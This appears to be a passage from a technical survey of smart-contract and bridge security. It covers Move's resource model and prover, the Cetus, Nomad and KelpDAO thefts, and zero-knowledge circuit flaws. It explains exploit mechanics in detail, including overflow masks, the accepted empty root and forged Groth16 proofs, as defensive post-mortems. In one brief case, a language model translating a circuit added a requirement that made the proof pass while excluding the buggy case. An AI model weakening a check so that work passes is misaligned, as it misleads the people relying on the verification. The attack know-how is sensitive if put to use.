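Solidity represents a token only as a number in a table, but Move can make it a resource, which is a value that always has exactly one owner. The fragment below is in the Aptos version of Move and is shortened from an example in *Agentic Specification Generator for Move Programs* (Fu, Xu and Kim, 2025).

```
1   struct Coin has store { value: u64 }
2   struct Balance has key { coin: Coin }
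3   public fun transfer(from: &signer, to: address, amount: u64) {
4     let coin = withdraw(signer::address_of(from), amount);
5     deposit(to, coin);
6   }
7   fun withdraw(addr: address, amount: u64): Coin {
8     let balance = &mut borrow_global_mut<Balance>(addr).coin.value;
9     assert!(*balance >= amount);
10    *balance = *balance - amount;
11    Coin { value: amount }
12  }
```

The words after `has` are permissions. `store` lets a program keep a coin inside other stored data, and `key` lets it place a balance directly in the blockchain's storage. A coin has neither `copy` nor `drop`, the permissions to duplicate and to discard. The compiler therefore rejects the program if someone deletes line 5, because the coin from line 4 would be discarded, or repeats it, because the coin has already gone to the recipient.

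| Fault in Solidity | What prevents it in Move | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting a payment twice, or losing it | Programs can't copy or discard a coin | The module that defines the coin can create or destroy coins by mistake |
| Rows that add up to more than the contract holds | Each row can contain the coins themselves | Contracts still keep other records as plain numbers, such as shares in a pool |
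| Moving somebody else's money | The network creates a `signer` only for an account that signed the transaction | A public function that accepts a plain address has no such protection |
| Reentrancy | Paying somebody doesn't run their code | Aptos now lets contracts call functions chosen at run time |

If the programmer left out line 10, the compiler would still accept the module, and every withdrawal would create new coins while leaving the old ones in place. This is the same bug as the missing subtraction in the WETH example. The rule against copying applies to all code except the module that defines the coin, so somebody has to check that module separately.

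Move's protection against reentrancy has weakened on Aptos. *Formal verification in Solidity and Move* (Bartoletti, Crafa and Lipparini, 2025) explains that in Move, the exact code each call will run can be determined at compile time. But contracts on Aptos can now store functions and call them later, and *Formal Verification of Imperative First-Class Functions in Move* (Grieskamp, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists callbacks during asset transfers among the typical uses.

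### The Move Prover

Move's designers developed a prover alongside the language. A developer writes the specification next to the code, and the prover translates both into logical formulas for an SMT solver to check. If one line of the specification for `withdraw` states that the new balance equals the old balance minus the amount, the proof fails when line 10 is missing.

Dill, Grieskamp and colleagues (2021) report in *Fast and Reliable Formal Verification of Smart Contracts with the Move Prover* that the prover checked all of Diem's contracts, about 8,800 lines of code with 6,500 lines of specification, in a few minutes. Diem's developers ran the prover on every change before accepting it. The prover is fast partly because Move restricts how programs use references, which let two parts of a program share a value. The restrictions are strict enough for the prover to replace references with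 ordinary values, so it never has to check whether a change in one place alters something elsewhere. Park, Zhang and colleagues, in *Securing Aptos Framework with Formal Verification*, later verified Aptos's standard contracts, which other developers build on.

Bartoletti and colleagues wrote 66 properties for three small contracts and compared the Move Prover with Certora's prover for Solidity. Some properties that are hard to prove in Solidity, such as that a bank's credits never exceed its assets, hold automatically in Move. Certora's specification language was more flexible and could describe several calls in a row, which the Move Prover's apparently could not. This matters for exchanges because the rule that nobody profits by trading back and forth involves two calls. The extension that Grieskamp and colleagues describe lets a specification refer to the state between two calls.

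### Scilla and Plutus

A Scilla contract can't call another contract and wait for the answer. The network delivers its messages, including payments, only after the contract has finished updating its own data. In the fund that Carol robbed, this order would have had the same effect as updating her row before the payment. Sergey's *Safe Smart Contract Programming with Scilla* treats computation, changes to stored data and communication as separate parts of a contract. According to Zilliqa's *Scilla*, the designers are also embedding the language in the proof assistant Coq so that people can prove properties of contracts there. Zilliqa now also runs EVM contracts, which don't get Scilla's protection.

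Plutus is based on Haskell, a functional language in which a function's result depends only on its inputs. Cardano's ledger consists of separate amounts of money, each of which a script can lock. A transaction spends whole amounts and creates new ones. Each script takes the entire transaction as input and either accepts or rejects it. A script can't call other contracts or change anything, so reentrancy is impossible. Plutus scripts compile to a small language called Plutus Core. Cardano's developers have defined Plutus Core and rules of the ledger in the proof assistant Agda.

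This design makes a different mistake possible. Suppose Ben offers two items for sale, and each item's script approves any transaction that pays Ben 100 ada, Cardano's currency. A buyer can take both items in one transaction and pay 100 ada once, because that payment satisfies both scripts. Both scripts run as Ben wrote them, but neither checks that the payment counts towards only one sale.

### How one unit bought an enormous position

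Depositors on Cetus choose a price range in which their tokens are available for trading. For a range above the current price, they have to supply only one of the pool's two tokens. The contract calculates the amount as

amount = L × (Q − P) × 2⁶⁴ / (P × Q)

where L is the size of the position, and P and Q are the square roots of the lowest and highest prices. The contract multiplies both roots by 2⁶⁴ so that it can store them as whole numbers.

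It does this calculation with 256-bit numbers. To multiply by 2⁶⁴, it shifts the number 64 places to the left, and any bits pushed past the top are lost. The shift is therefore safe only if L × (Q − P) is below 2¹⁹². A function in integer-mate, an open-source mathematics library that Cetus developed, was supposed to check this:

```
fun checked_shlw(n: u256): (u256, bool) {
  let mask = 0xffffffffffffffff << 192;
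  if (n > mask) (0, true) else (n << 64, false)
}
```

The second result indicates whether the number was too large. But `mask` is 2²⁵⁶ − 2¹⁹² when it should be 2¹⁹². On a four-digit decimal counter, the same mistake would be to check for numbers above 9,000 before multiplying by ten, when any number from 1,000 up is too large. The number 1,002 would pass the check, become 10,020 and lose its first digit, leaving 20.

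The table shows what happened in one of the attacker's transactions, calculated from the inputs in Dedaub's *The Cetus AMM $200M Hack* (2025).

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| L, chosen by the attacker | 1.04 × 10³⁴ |
| L × (Q − P) | 2¹⁹² + 4.9 × 10²³ |
| What remained after the shift | 9.1 × 10⁴² |
| P × Q | 3.7 × 10⁵¹ |
| Amount charged | 1 unit, after rounding up |
| Correct amount | 3.2 × 10²⁵ units |

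The attacker chose the smallest L for which the product reaches 2¹⁹². If L had been one lower, the shift would have been correct and the contract would have aborted, because the correct amount is more than a million times too large for the 64-bit number the function returns.

The attacker first borrowed about 10 million haSUI, a token for staked SUI, in a flash swap that pushed the pool's price down. They then opened a position in a price range about 2% wide, paid one unit (the smallest amount the contract can record) and withdrew the liquidity in several steps. Less than a millionth of the position was enough to claim everything the pool could hold. After repaying the loan, they kept about 10 million haSUI and 5.8 million SUI from this one transaction, according to the news site ChainCatcher. They used the same method on other pools. Sui's validators later froze about $162 million of the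 stolen funds (Blockworks, *Sui shares details on $220M Cetus exploit, vows to step up security*).

Move aborts a transaction if an addition or multiplication produces a number that is too large, but not if a left shift does. Dedaub points out that this is normal for languages with checked arithmetic, and Solidity treats shifts the same way. Move's resource rules didn't help either, because nobody copied a coin. The pool paid out real coins to the holder of a position, and the false record was L, a plain number that those rules don't protect.

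### The line that was missing

The function needed this specification:

```
ensures result_2 || result_1 == n * 18446744073709551616;
```

The specification requires the function either to report an overflow or to return exactly n × 2⁶⁴. Numbers in Move's specification language have no maximum size, so this multiplication can't lose any bits. The prover would find a counterexample, such as n = 2¹⁹², for which the function returns zero and reports no overflow. A fuzzer would probably find one with its first random 256-bit number, since practically all such numbers violate the specification.

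In early 2023, OtterSec reviewed an earlier version of Cetus for Aptos and reported that this shift had no overflow check. The developers added one, but they wrote the faulty version when they moved the code to Sui a few months later. Dedaub reports that OtterSec and MoveBit reviewed the Sui code without noticing the fault, and that a review by Zellic in April 2025 found only minor issues. The library may have been outside the auditors' scope.

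The published accounts of the theft mention no formal proof, and the tools for producing one were hard to get. Bartoletti and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that the Aptos version of the prover was the only supported one that they knew of. The company Asymptotic had built a prover for Sui and used it in its own audits, but news of the prover's public release is dated May 31, nine days after the theft (Anderson, 2025, *Sui Prover Enhances Smart Contract Verification on Sui Blockchain*).

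The first repair was also wrong. It compared n with the right limit but rejected only larger numbers, so 2¹⁹² itself still passed. Peera's *Dissecting the Cetus Protocol Exploit on Sui* describes a second repair that fixed this. Checking the first repair against the specification above would have exposed the error.

Language models can now write many such specifications, but they usually start from the code. Fu and colleagues' tool produced specifications that passed the prover for 84% of 357 functions in Aptos's core contracts. *Hybrid Mechanical and Agentic Specification Inference* (Grieskamp, Zhang and Kashyap, 2026) combined an AI agent with a program that calculates exactly what a function does, and the agent completed over 90% of its runs. For `checked_shlw`, an exact description of the code would be that the function reports an overflow when n exceeds `mask`. The prover would accept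 this description even though it repeats the code's mistake. A useful specification has to come from the function's purpose, which a model might infer from its name.

An automated attacker could probably have found the flaw, because the library was public and finding L takes a single division. The tests of AI agents described earlier used EVM contracts, so they offer no direct evidence of this. The library was also an attractive target because one flaw in it could affect many exchanges. Hacken's *[SUI] Full Math Library* names four other projects that reused it. Hacken also describes a second function with an unchecked shift, which Cetus advised developers in September 2025 to stop using. It did little harm because hardly anybody called it.

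### How much the record shows

No well-known theft from a Move contract used reentrancy or a copied coin. This is weak evidence that Move is safer, because there are few Move contracts to rob. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) counts 218 thefts from January 2022 to March 2026, of which 14 used reentrancy. Move accounted for about 1% of published audit findings in each year from 2023 to 2025, a rough measure of how much Move code there is. If Move contracts were as prone to reentrancy as all others, one would expect about 0.14 reentrancy thefts from them. The record would have to be about twenty times larger for the absence of such thefts to mean much. Beyer's data has no separate category for Scilla or Plutus.

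The Cetus theft accounts for over three-quarters of the $288 million that Beyer attributes to arithmetic errors, but a single theft doesn't show that Move is more prone to such errors than other languages.

Move's design is a better reason for confidence. Before running any Move code, the network checks the bytecode and rejects programs that copy coins, even if an attacker wrote the bytecode by hand. But this checker is complicated and has had bugs. *Defense-in-Depth Runtime Safety in Move* (Gao, Grieskamp and colleagues, 2026) describes one that let a program duplicate an uncopyable value by putting it inside a stored function and copying the function. Auditors found it before release. Zellic's *The Billion Dollar Move Bug* describes another, in code shared by all versions of Move, that would have let attackers bypass several safety checks.

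Aptos now repeats some of these checks while a contract runs. In Gao and colleagues' benchmark, checking types and permissions this way reduced transactions per second by 28–29%, or by 10–11% when the network's standard contracts were treated as trusted and idle processors were used. Sui's developers instead redesigned the part of the checker that tracks references. *Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions* (Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof in Lean that the new rules prevent references to data that no longer exists. The team wrote the 39,000 lines in about a month with an AI assistant. The proof covers a model of the checker, so the production code could still contain a mistake. The team tested the model against programs from the real compiler's test suite.

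Other recent proofs concern the contracts themselves. Certora's *The Most Comprehensive Formal Verification On Sui* (2026) describes how an attempt to prove that liquidation always improves a loan exposed a flaw in the lending protocol Suilend. Suppose a borrower has 100 of collateral and 96 of debt, and liquidators receive a 5% bonus. A liquidator who repays 20 of the debt takes 21 of collateral, which leaves 79 of collateral and 76 of debt. The debt has risen from 96% to 96.2% of the collateral, and each further liquidation raises it more. This happens whenever the ratio starts above 1/1.05, or about 95.2%. Move's rules permit this because all the coins go where the code sends them. Suilend's developers fixed the flaw by limiting the bonus according to the current ratio.

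## Nomad, KelpDAO and the verification of bridges

A contract on one blockchain can't read another blockchain. This is a problem for bridges, which release or mint assets on one blockchain after a message that somebody has locked or burned assets on another. Suppose Alice locks 10 ether in a contract on Ethereum, the escrow. A second contract on another network then mints 10 tokens for her, each a claim on one locked ether. To get ether back, she burns tokens and the escrow releases the same amount. The bridge is safe if the claims never exceed the assets behind them:

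```
assets locked in the escrow  ≥  tokens minted on all other blockchains
```

To see what this property requires, count a transfer as in transit when one side has acted and the other has not.

| Event | Locked | Minted | In transit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice locks 10 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| The other network mints 10 | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| Alice burns 4 | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| The escrow releases 4 | −4 | 0 | −4 |

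Each event preserves the equation locked = minted + in transit, and the amount in transit is never negative, so the locked amount is always at least the minted amount. A release without a burn would break the equation. A prover can check that each contract uses a message only once and pays out the stated amount, but it can't check from the contract alone whether the message is true, because that depends on outside evidence.

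### Three kinds of evidence

Many bridges rely on trusted signers, who watch the source blockchain and sign a statement about each event, and the contract counts the signatures. An attacker can forge a message by stealing enough keys or by giving the signers false information.

A light client is a contract that checks the other blockchain's consensus, the process by which its validators agree on blocks. It does this by verifying the validators' signatures on a summary of each block. The summary contains a root, a short fingerprint of all the data in the block. Anyone can then prove that a message is in the block by supplying the few hashes that connect the message to the root.

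These checks can use a lot of gas. With a validity proof, a program outside the blockchain does the checks and produces a short zero-knowledge proof that it did them correctly. In *zkBridge*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built a prototype that carries messages from the Cosmos network to Ethereum. The prototype generated a proof in under 20 seconds, and Ethereum could check the proof using less than 230,000 gas.

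Nomad used a cheaper variant called optimistic verification, in which the contract accepts a root after a waiting period unless somebody challenges it.

### Nomad's empty root

On August 1, 2022, hundreds of people took about $190 million from Nomad's escrow on Ethereum. Simplified from the code in gmhacker.eth's *Hack Analysis*, the function that carried out messages was:

```
process(message):
    require(acceptableRoot(messages[hash(message)]))
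    messages[hash(message)] = PROCESSED
    carry out the message
```

For each proved message, the table `messages` stores the root under which it was proved. For any other message, the table returns zero, because the EVM treats unused storage as zero. This was safe as long as zero was not an approved root. But a routine upgrade passed zero to the function `initialize`, which approves whatever root it receives.

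| Message | Stored value | Accepted before the upgrade | Accepted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved under an approved root | That root | Yes | Yes |
| Never proved | 0 | No | Yes |
| Already carried out | `PROCESSED` | No | No |

The first thief took 100 WBTC, about $2.3 million, with a single call and no flash loan. Nobody could send the same message again, but anyone could copy it and replace the recipient's address with their own. The copy had a different hash, so the contract accepted it as a new message. *The Nomad Bridge Hack* (Behnke, 2022) reports 960 transactions with 1,175 withdrawals, which left $1,794 in the bridge. According to Forkast, PeckShield counted more than 300 takers, not all of them bad actors. The takers had returned over $25 million by August 10 (Malwa, 2022).

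Nomad's code keeps its approved roots in a table called `confirmAt`, so the missing rule takes one line:

```
confirmAt[0] == 0
```

A prover would have tried `initialize` with every possible input and returned zero as a counterexample. As with Euler, a proof from before the upgrade would not have covered the flaw. The prover would also have missed it if the specification's author had assumed that developers always supply a genuine root. Tong reports in *You Could Have Found the Nomad Hack* that no audit had included the vulnerable code.

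An automated attacker could have found this flaw very easily, because the contract accepted any well-formed message it hadn't seen before. A fuzzer that sent made-up withdrawals to a copy of the blockchain would have succeeded almost at once. gmhacker.eth's exploit is 87 lines long and drains the bridge in one transaction. gmhacker.eth dates the upgrade to April 21, while Behnke, citing Nomad's post-mortem, gives June 21. Even if the later date is right, the flaw was open for six weeks.

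### KelpDAO's single signing service

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token representing ether that earns rewards by helping to secure Ethereum and other services. It used LayerZero to move rsETH between networks. LayerZero is a messaging protocol that lets each application choose which signing services, called decentralized verifier networks, must approve its messages. Each verifier network reads the source blockchain through nodes, which are servers that report its state, and signs the messages it finds there.

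According to LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), KelpDAO once required two services but later switched to one, run by LayerZero. OpenZeppelin describes a single service as a common default.

The attack began on March 6, 2026, when somebody tricked a LayerZero developer into downloading malware. With the developer's credentials, the attacker got into the company's cloud systems and altered two of its nodes. These gave false answers to the signing service but correct ones to LayerZero's monitoring tools. On April 18 the attacker flooded the outside nodes with traffic, leaving the service with only the altered ones. About an hour later, the service signed a message saying that 116,500 rsETH were on their way from the Unichain network. Two security companies that LayerZero hired attribute the attack to North Korea.

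| | Last message sent by Unichain | Last message accepted by Ethereum | rsETH in the escrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | 307 | 307 | 116,723 |
| After the theft | 307 | 308 | 223 |

The stolen rsETH was worth about $292 million. A second forged message, for another 40,000 rsETH, failed because KelpDAO had frozen the recipient's address.

The contracts ran as written. They required a signature from the chosen service and got a genuine one, since nobody had stolen the keys. A proof that the escrow releases tokens only for signed messages would have been correct but not have prevented the theft. The theft instead broke the rule that Ethereum accepts only messages that Unichain sent. No contract on Ethereum can check this directly, although a computer with honest sources on both networks can.

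### How the loss reached Aave

The thief deposited 89,567 of the stolen rsETH in Aave and borrowed about $193 million in ether tokens against it, according to Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)*. Aave's contracts also worked as written. The thief's accounts were healthy at the oracle's price, so they would have satisfied the rule proved for Euler's second version, that healthy accounts stay healthy.

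Two days later, some rsETH had returned to the escrow, but the escrow still held only 40,373 rsETH to back 152,577 on other networks. Aave calculated its losses for two ways KelpDAO might divide the shortfall.

| Who bears the shortfall | Fall in the token's value | Aave's uncollectable debt |
|---|---|---|
| All holders of rsETH | 15.1% | $123.7 million |
| Only holders outside Ethereum's main network | 73.5% there | $230.1 million |

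Many users had borrowed close to 95% of their collateral's value. A 15.1% fall in the price of rsETH reduces collateral worth 100 to 84.9, so lenders lose about 10 on a debt of 95. Depositors also had trouble withdrawing, because borrowers had taken nearly all the WETH in Aave's main pools.

The lenders probably avoided most of these losses. Aave later liquidated the thief's remaining positions, and Arbitrum's Security Council froze some of the money, according to The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions*. AMBCrypto's *Aave restores lending activity as rsETH recovery refills 117K tokens* reports that a joint recovery effort replaced about 117,000 rsETH.

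### Would a model of the whole system have helped?

Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal modelling, argues in *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) that KelpDAO could have found the weakness before deployment. On its account, a formal model has to name everything the bridge depends on, including the signing service, and the modeller then asks what happens if an attacker controls each part. With only one signing service, a single forged message can empty the escrow. The team could then have added a second service or limited withdrawals.

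This is correct, but the weakness could be found without a model, because the number of required services was public on the blockchain (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, *Lessons Not Learned*, 2026). LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) says that the company had advised KelpDAO to use several services. If so, KelpDAO had already heard the model's main conclusion. LayerZero shares the responsibility, since it ran the only service. According to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response*, LayerZero later conceded that it should not have been the sole signer for high-value transfers, and it now refuses that role.

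A model could also miss the way the attack actually worked. Runtime Verification describes the money as sitting behind "a single key", but the attacker corrupted the data and never had the key. The difference matters when choosing a repair:

| Services required | What the attacker controls | Does a forged message pass? |
|---|---|---|
| One | That service's key or all its data | Yes |
| Two, with separate data sources | One service's key or data | No |
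| Two, with the same data sources | The shared data | Yes |

A model in which attackers can only steal keys would wrongly show the arrangement in the last row to be safe. Modelling could be most useful here, because two services look safe unless somebody checks where they get their data. The model also has to stay up to date. If LayerZero's account is right, a model of KelpDAO's original arrangement would have included two services, and the later change would have made its conclusions obsolete.

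Ahmadvand and colleagues built models of this kind for past attacks. They described each bridge by its keys, signature thresholds, delays and ways of releasing money, and used the model checker PRISM to explore every state the attack could reach. In the KelpDAO model, requiring an independent second service stops the theft. But the researchers derived their list of weaknesses from the same attacks, so this success doesn't show that they would have predicted the attacks.

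Their check of old blockchain data is more informative. The weakness was visible on the blockchain beforehand in 21 of the 29 incidents caused by a bridge's set-up rather than a bug. The other eight involved off-chain software, keys kept in one place, or a website. The check didn't include bridges that nobody had robbed, so it can't show how many warnings would have been false alarms.

An attacker could use the same public data and a short script to list every LayerZero application that relies on one service. Robbing KelpDAO also took six weeks of deception and work inside a company's network, which the smart-contract benchmarks described earlier don't test.

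### Six thefts by cause

The losses below come from Ahmadvand and colleagues, except the figure for Liquid, which comes from TRM Labs' *2026's Biggest Hack To Date* (2026). Estimates vary with the prices used. TRM Labs puts the Ronin loss at $625 million.

| Bridge | Loss | What failed | Could a proof about the bridge's contracts have excluded it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wormhole, February 2022 | $320 million | The code that checked signatures accepted invalid ones | Yes |
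| Ronin, March 2022 | $540 million | The attacker had five of nine signing keys, and five were enough | No |
| Nomad, August 2022 | $190 million | An upgrade approved the empty root | Yes |
| BNB bridge, October 2022 | $569 million | A bug in the code that checked messages | Yes, if it covered the faulty code |
| KelpDAO, April 2026 | $292 million | The only signing service received false data | No |
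| Liquid Network, September 2026 | $319 million | The network's own software accepted coins with no backing | No |

Liquid is a separate blockchain for moving bitcoin. A group of companies holds the real bitcoin, and 11 of 15 signers have to approve a withdrawal. Liquid hides the amounts in transactions, so each one carries a proof that its amounts are valid. Checking these proofs is slow, so the software stores the results. Outside analysts think a flaw in how it stores them let an invalid amount pass as already checked. The attacker created about 4,000 unbacked coins and received about 4,000 real bitcoin roughly half an hour later. The attacker returned 85% of the bitcoin after Liquid's developers fixed the software.

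No signer lost a key, but having 15 signers didn't help because their software treated the false coins as genuine. Two signing services that share data have the same weakness. Ruling it out would have required either a proof about the blockchain's software or signers who ran independently written versions of that software.

Bugs in bridge code are still common, causing 15 of the 22 incidents that Ahmadvand and colleagues list for January to July 2026. But since 2023, faults in how people set up and ran bridges have accounted for 88% of the money lost, or 82% excluding KelpDAO.

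### What proofs about bridges assume

The basic safety argument for a light client assumes that the client accepts a block only if validators with more than two-thirds of the stake (the money they lose for cheating) have signed it, and that dishonest validators hold less than one-third. Some honest validators must then have signed every block the client accepts. Since honest validators don't sign false blocks, nobody can forge a block that the client accepts.

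This conclusion depends on the light client having the right list of validators. Former validators who have withdrawn their stake can sign a false block without losing anything, so an old list is dangerous. Whoever deploys the contract also has to supply the first list, and a mistake there could do as much damage as Nomad's empty root. The argument also doesn't show that the source blockchain follows its own rules. A light client would have accepted Liquid's block with the unbacked coins, because the network had accepted it.

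Validity proofs don't remove these assumptions. Xie and colleagues describe their design as secure "without external trust assumptions", meaning it needs no extra group of signers. It still relies on the source blockchain's validators and on the code that checks the proofs.

A limit on withdrawals is easier to guarantee, because a prover can check it within one contract, without assuming anything about signers or validators. Suppose the escrow starts with an allowance C that refills at a rate r, and somebody stops all withdrawals after a time t. If the escrow holds V, Ahmadvand and colleagues give this bound:

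```
loss  ≤  the smaller of V and C + r × t
```

KelpDAO would have lost at most $1.04 million if withdrawals had been limited to an allowance of $1 million, refilling at $1 million a day, and stopped after one hour. A limit this low would also delay honest users who want to move large sums. A limit of 5% of the escrow per day, which still earns the top rating from Ahmadvand and colleagues, would have kept the loss below about $15 million. Either bound holds only if the limit covers every way to withdraw money and the attacker can't raise the limit.

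Bridges that use cryptographic proofs can also have ordinary bugs. In June 2025, ChainSecurity reported that a library for checking proofs about another blockchain's data could accept false ones. *Understanding Verification Vulnerabilities in Cross-chain Bridges* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker used forged proofs to mint a billion tokens on Hyperbridge in April 2026. Ahmadvand and colleagues put the attacker's gain at only about $2.5 million.

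Wang and colleagues also found 1,482 flaws in how bridges check messages, using 588 audit reports from 36 projects. Only 45 were in signature checks or other cryptography. Almost half were failures to reject malformed or unexpected input, and 144 were in the code that decides which roots or validators a bridge accepts, where Nomad's flaw was.

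## Zero-knowledge circuits and the rollups that rely on them

A rollup executes transactions outside Ethereum but keeps its users' deposits in a contract on Ethereum. Its operator runs a batch of transactions and sends the contract a new root, a hash that represents all users' balances. In a zero-knowledge rollup, the operator also sends a short proof that the new root follows from the old one. If the proof passes the contract's check, the contract accepts the root and pays withdrawals based on it. Ethereum doesn't rerun the transactions, so anyone who can get a false proof accepted may be able to withdraw other people's deposits.

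### Equations instead of a program

Each proof is about a circuit, a set of equations that describe a correct computation. The numbers in the equations come from a finite field, the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with arithmetic that wraps around. If p is 97, then 5 − 9 is 93. Some numbers are public, such as the two roots. The prover chooses the others, called the witness, and can keep them private. An accepted proof is meant to show that the prover knows a witness that satisfies every equation.

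Soundness means that nobody can prove a false statement. It can fail because of a fault in the proof system, or because the circuit is under-constrained, meaning that it lacks an equation it needs and so accepts a false witness.

Suppose a circuit checks withdrawals. The balance left over, v, must not be negative, but a finite field has no negative numbers. The circuit therefore requires v to fit into four bits:

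```
v = balance − withdrawal
v = b0 + 2·b1 + 4·b2 + 8·b3
b × (b − 1) = 0     for each of b0, b1, b2, b3
```

The last line restricts each b to 0 or 1, so v must lie between 0 and 15. Suppose the programmer forgets that line, and Alice has a balance of 5.

| Alice withdraws | v | Witness (b0, b1, b2, b3) | Second equation | Missing equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | Holds | Holds |
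| 9 | 93 | 93, 0, 0, 0 | Holds | Fails, since 93 × 92 = 20 in this field |

Alice withdraws 9 units and has 93 left. Real circuits often use primes of about 254 bits, which would make her new balance enormous.

Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the mistake, because the unmodified software always fills in 0s and 1s, and only a prover who changes it will supply 93.

Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, analysed 141 vulnerabilities in systems that use SNARKs, a common family of short proofs. They object to calling SNARKs "just math" because a security proof on paper doesn't cover the code that implements the scheme.

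### Two ways to forge Zcash

Zcash is a separate blockchain on which users can hide who pays whom and how much. The network accepts a hidden payment if a zero-knowledge proof shows that the sender owns unspent coins worth that amount. A thief who breaks the proof system's soundness can therefore create coins without anyone seeing it.

On March 1, 2018, Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, found such a flaw in the published description of its proof system. The procedure for generating the system's public parameters also produced some unnecessary values, and a cheater who had them could turn a proof of one statement into a valid-looking proof of another. According to Electric Coin Company's *Zcash Counterfeiting Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* (2019), the Zcash software didn't include these values, but a public transcript of the procedure did. The company deleted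 the transcript and pretended this was an accident. Only four people knew about the flaw until an upgrade replaced the proof system on October 28, and the company disclosed it in February 2019.

Verifying the circuit would not have helped, because its equations were not at fault. The proof system itself lacked a security proof. The paper relied mainly on the proof for an older, similar system, and the company's team tried to write a new proof in 2017 without noticing the flaw. A proof checker would have exposed the gap only if the formal description had included the unnecessary values.

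The flaw that came to light in 2026 was a missing equation. It was in Orchard, a pool of hidden coins that Zcash had introduced in May 2022. To spend a coin there, its owner publishes a number called a nullifier, and the network rejects any nullifier it has seen before. The nullifier depends on a secret key, so the circuit has to check that the spender used the right key for the coin. In simplified form, it checks that

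address = key × base

where the address and the base belong to the coin. With ordinary numbers, a coin might have the address 12, the base 3 and the key 4. But as OSV's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026) explains, no equation forced the circuit to multiply by the coin's own base. A cheater could use the key 6 with the base 2, which also gives 12. The wrong key produces a new nullifier, so the network would accept the same coin again. The real circuit multiplies points on an elliptic curve, but the trick is the same. The repair was to add a constraint that copies the correct base into the multiplication.

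Taylor Hornby, a security researcher working for the Zcash organisation Shielded Labs, found the flaw on May 29, 2026, during a targeted review of the circuit using Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released the day before. Hornby also used the model to help write an exploit that created unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*). Several audits had missed the flaw, and the price of Zcash's currency fell by more than 40% after the disclosure, according to BlockSec (2026). So an automated attacker could have found this flaw, at least with an expert directing it.

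Zcash's developers disabled Orchard within days and reopened it with a corrected circuit on June 3. The network never lets more value leave the pool than has entered it, which protects the total supply. But if a forger had withdrawn counterfeit funds first, honest holders could have been unable to withdraw theirs. Wilcox and colleagues think this is unlikely, but cryptography alone can't rule it out, because a forged payment looks exactly like a legitimate one.

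### A proof that missed the flaw

By early May 2026, weeks before Hornby's discovery, oxarbitrage had proved in Lean that Orchard's multiplication method gives the right result (*Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack*). The theorem is about a mathematical model of the method that multiplies the base it receives, but the deployed circuit did not force a prover to do the same.

After the repair, two consultants from zkSecurity, a firm that audits such systems, spent a week on Orchard and proved its entire main circuit sound. They translated the circuit into Lean by hand with AI's help, and they warn that they may have accidentally verified a different circuit from the one Zcash uses.

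They give an example of how this can hide a bug. One component computes a hash, and for an empty message it lets the prover flip the sign of part of the result. When the proof failed, the language model translating this component added a requirement that messages contain at least one piece. That made the theorem true but excluded the case with the bug. Orchard never hashes an empty message, so its coins were safe, but another project that reused the component might not be. zkSecurity is now working on a version that a program checks against the original constraints.

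### Flaws in rollups, and thefts

In September 2023, the security firm ChainLight found a soundness flaw in the circuits of zkSync Era, a rollup on Ethereum. A malicious prover could have altered the transactions in a block and still produced a proof accepted by the rollup's contract on Ethereum. Blockworks' *ChainLight saved zkSync Era from $1.9B exploit* reports that 100,000 ether were at risk. The $1.9 billion in the title would require a price of $19,000 per ether, about ten times the price at the time. Other safeguards would have made the theft difficult, and the rollup's developers fixed the flaw before anyone exploited it. ChainLight received $50,000 in stablecoins for the report, according to ChainCatcher's *The security agency ChainLight received a $50,000 bounty from Matter Labs* (2023).

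In July 2025 somebody reported another flaw in the same rollup, this time in recent code that had passed an audit. ZKsync's *Incident Report* explains that the rollup divides its work among several circuits, which pass results to each other as short commitments. A fault in one commitment could have let a malicious validator present invalid inputs as valid. The developers also repaired this flaw in time.

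The first known thefts from live zero-knowledge systems came in early 2026, and they needed no new cryptography. FoomCash, a lottery, and Veil Cash both used a proof system called Groth16. To check a Groth16 proof, which consists of three values A, B and C, a contract tests an equation like this one:

```
A × B  =  α × β  +  L × γ  +  C × δ
```

The contract computes L from the public claim, such as who receives the money. The Greek letters are public constants from the setup. The real values are points on elliptic curves, and the products are a special operation on them. Both projects had skipped the last step of the setup, so γ and δ were equal. A forger could then choose A = α, B = β and C = −L. The last two terms cancel, so the equation holds for any claim. When γ and δ differ, the forger would need C = −L × γ / δ, and a proper setup keeps that ratio secret.

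FoomCash lost $2.26 million, according to Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof* (2026), though rescuers took part of the money to protect it. Both thefts would have been impossible if γ and δ had been different, which takes one comparison to check. zkSecurity notes that auditors usually don't examine the setup, but that a very simple prompt to an AI model reveals this mistake immediately.

In June 2026 thieves robbed two abandoned products of the company Aztec. The first thief took about $2.19 million from Aztec Connect, a rollup, by creating balances with no deposits behind them. According to Blockaid's *$2.19M Drained on Aztec*, the thief did not break the proof system. BlockSec's *~$5.98M Lost* (2026) traces the theft to a parameter that the contract never checked against its expected value. Days later, somebody took $2.165 million from a 2021 Aztec payments product. Rekt's *Aztec Bridge* explains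 that two parts of the code read different portions of the same transaction data and produced different results.

A perfect circuit would have prevented neither theft. The contract itself must ensure that it pays out only according to the data that the proof covers. A prover for ordinary contracts could check this rule, but Aztec could not have repaired the older contract, which is immutable.

### Looking for a second witness

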